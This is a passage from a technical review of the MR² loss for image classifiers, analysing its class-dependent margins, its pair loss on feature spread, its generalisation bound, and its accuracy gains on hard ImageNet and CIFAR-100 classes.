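| Moderately wide | 1 | 0.2025 | 1.2025 | 1.063 | 2.04 |

If an image's true class leads its only rival by 3, the loss is 0.14 with a margin of 1.6 and 0.25 with a margin of 2.4. Training therefore keeps pushing for a larger lead in the wide class, which has the larger margin. When the training images can be separated, this moves the boundary towards the compact class and leaves more room for new images on the wide class's side. In the Gaussian model of class errors, moving the boundary this way can equalise the two classes' error rates without changing the spread of either class.

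The second pair in the table is closer to ImageNet, where the average ratio of spread to mean length is about 0.33. At that ratio, spread contributes only about a tenth of the sum, and the two margins differ by 4%. The sum is the average squared length of a class's feature vectors, so a shorter mean can offset a wider spread. If the mean of the moderately wide class were 10% shorter, its sum would be 1.01 and it would get the smaller margin. The margins therefore follow spread only loosely on ImageNet.

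### Penalising distant pairs

The other part of MR² acts on the features themselves. For an image $x$ with feature vector $h$, it compares $h$ with the feature vectors $h^+$ of other images from the same class:

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = \ln\Big[1 + \sum_{x^+} e^{\lVert h - h^+\rVert^2 - 2\bar s}\Big]$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average of $s_k^2$ over all classes. The threshold $2\bar s$ is the mean squared distance between two images in an average class. If $\bar s$ is 4, a pair at a squared distance of 12 adds $e^4$, or about 55, to the sum, while a pair at 6 adds 0.14. The most distant pairs therefore contribute most of the loss, and they are more common in wide classes.

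Some pairs are far apart because one image is mislabelled. If a tiger were labelled "tiger cat", this loss would pull it towards the domestic cats. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with label noise.

Neural collapse has not removed the spread within classes on ImageNet, so a loss like this can still reduce it. Zhu and colleagues point out that in the original study of neural collapse, the ratio of variance within classes to variance between them was around 0.0001 for MNIST and above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. They also tracked the spread of easy, medium and hard classes while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With the ordinary loss, the difference in spread between easy and hard classes grew steadily.

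### What the bound guarantees

Zhu and colleagues derive their margins from an upper bound on the error rate for new images. The bound adds three terms: the training loss with the margins included, a complexity term, and a small remainder that shrinks as the training set grows. The complexity term is

$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}\,\Lambda K}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + s_k^2}{\gamma_k^2}}$$

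where $\Lambda$ is the largest length allowed for a weight vector. Wide classes and classes with long means increase it, and larger margins reduce it but make the training loss harder to lower. For a fixed average margin, the cube-root formula makes this term as small as possible.

On ImageNet, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With a thousand classes, 1.2 million images, margins of 2, and weights and features of length 1, the complexity term is about 80, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes a fixed encoder and varies only the final layer, so it doesn't cover an encoder that learns from the same images. Such an encoder can make the features of its training images compact but not those of new images.

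A similar bound applies to each class, with a complexity term proportional to $\sqrt{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + s_k^2}\,/\,\gamma_k$. For the first two classes in the margin table, this quantity is 1.41 and 2.60 with equal margins of 2, and 1.77 and 2.17 with the MR² margins. The bounds for the two classes move closer together, but their error rates may not, because a class with a high bound can have few errors and lowering the bound does not guarantee that the class improves.

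### Gains for easy and hard classes

Despite the loose theory, MR² raised accuracy on hard classes in every ImageNet network that Zhu and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages:

| Network | Easy | Hard | Easy errors removed | Hard errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 88.5 → 89.9 | 52.6 → 55.9 | 12 | 7 |
| MoCo ResNet-50, frozen encoder | 89.0 → 89.6 | 50.7 → 52.7 | 5 | 4 |
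| CLIP ResNet-50 | 91.1 → 91.5 | 56.4 → 59.6 | 4 | 7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 91.4 → 91.7 | 57.0 → 59.8 | 3 | 7 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 94.5 → 94.8 | 62.7 → 66.1 | 5 | 9 |

MoCo uses contrastive pre-training, and MAE uses masked modelling. The researchers trained the CLIP and MAE networks further on ImageNet, so the CLIP figures are not comparable with the earlier ones based on class names.

In the CLIP and MAE networks, hard classes gained more than easy ones both in points and in the share of errors removed. In the other two, they gained more only in points. Most of the gap between easy and hard classes remained in all four networks. For MAE, it shrank from 31.8 to 28.7 points.

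The result for training from scratch is the least convincing. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 71.7% overall accuracy without MR² and 74.2% with it, while the ResNet-50 of Cui and colleagues averaged about 78% without MR², so a better training schedule might have produced the same improvement. On the CLIP ResNet-50, though, MR² clearly beat the 13 alternatives, none of which raised accuracy on hard classes by more than 0.9 points. MR² added about as much with stronger data augmentation as without it.

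To find out which part of MR² matters, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with different losses. The first row gives accuracies, and the others give changes in percentage points:

| Loss | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 71.0 | 56.7 |
| Same margin for every class | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Class-dependent margins | +0.6 | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Ordinary with pair loss, threshold of zero | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
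| Ordinary with pair loss, usual threshold | +0.9 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Both parts of MR² | +1.4 | +2.8 | +5.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the margins helped hard classes more than the pair loss did. With three other networks on that dataset, the margins alone added 1.7 to 2.8 points on hard classes, and the pair loss added another 0.9 to 1.5. On ImageNet, the margins and the pair loss contributed about equally to overall accuracy.

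### Whether narrower spread caused the gains

Two results support the causal reading. MR² kept the spreads of easy and hard classes closer together throughout ImageNet training, and the hard classes gained the most accuracy. The pair loss, which targets spread directly, also raised accuracy on hard CIFAR-100 classes when used with the ordinary loss.

Neither result is very strong. The ImageNet comparison covers only three groups of classes, and the spreads appear to have been measured on the training images, where the loss penalises them directly. Zhu and colleagues do not report whether the individual classes that became most compact also gained the most accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the pair loss helped medium classes as much as hard ones. It helped less with a threshold of zero, even though that setting penalises every pair and should make classes at least as compact.

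Besides changing the spread, MR² raised the smallest angle between any two weight vectors in the final layer from 58.4 to 81.8 degrees, so the classes that had been most alike moved much further apart. Hard classes may have improved because of this separation, either alone or together with narrower spread.

The MoCo experiment is the clearest evidence of another cause. Zhu and colleagues froze the encoder and used only the margins, so every image had the same feature vector with and without MR². Accuracy on hard classes still rose by 2.0 points, and at least this gain must have come from the final layer. The gain is small next to the gap of 38.3 points, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the final layer is not the main problem. Some of the gain may not come from class-dependent margins, because dividing all the logits by 2 also changes how fast the final layer learns. The control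 with the same margin for every class covers only the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100.

Results with CLIP give another reason for doubt. CLIP's feature vectors all have length 1, so $\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + s_k^2$ is 1 for every class and the usual formula gives equal margins. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure length with the $L_3$ norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the entries' absolute values. This norm is 1 for the vector (1, 0) and 0.89 for (0.71, 0.71). The $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values, ranks them the other way, at 1 for the first vector and 1.41 for the second. The two norms should therefore tend to give larger margins to different classes, yet both raised accuracy on hard classes, $L_1$ by 1.8 points and $L_3$ by 2.8. So it may not matter very much in CLIP which classes get the larger margins, though the pair loss could account for the gain that the two versions share.

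Other methods that affect compactness have had much smaller effects. DFL, one of the alternatives to MR², pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class, and it raised accuracy on hard classes by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on ImageNet. We can't interpret these gains properly without knowing how much DFL reduced the spread. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) instead used a penalty that increased the variance within classes and moved the class means closer together, and neither training nor validation accuracy changed. But this was overall accuracy, which could hide losses in a few classes, and the added variance may have been in directions that the final layer ignores.

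A better test would first compare changes in spread and accuracy for each class on test images. It should measure spread relative to the distance from other classes, because MR² could lower $s_k^2$ just by shrinking all the features. *CÆNL* (2026) likewise recommends measuring separation as well as contraction.

Researchers could also train a new final layer, using the ordinary loss, on an encoder trained with MR² and on one trained without it. If accuracy on hard classes were still higher with the MR² encoder, its features would be better. If the difference disappeared, the gain would have come from the boundaries.

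The most direct test of spread would be to apply the pair loss to a randomly chosen half of ImageNet's 333 hard classes, keeping all margins equal. If the change in accuracy varies by about six points from class to class, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so an effect of two points would be detectable. The pair loss could raise accuracy in the chosen half by lowering it for similar classes in the other half, so researchers would need to compare both halves with an ordinary network. They could also penalise spread only in directions that the final layer ignores. If that helped just as much, the pair loss would be working in some way other than keeping images on the right side of a boundary.
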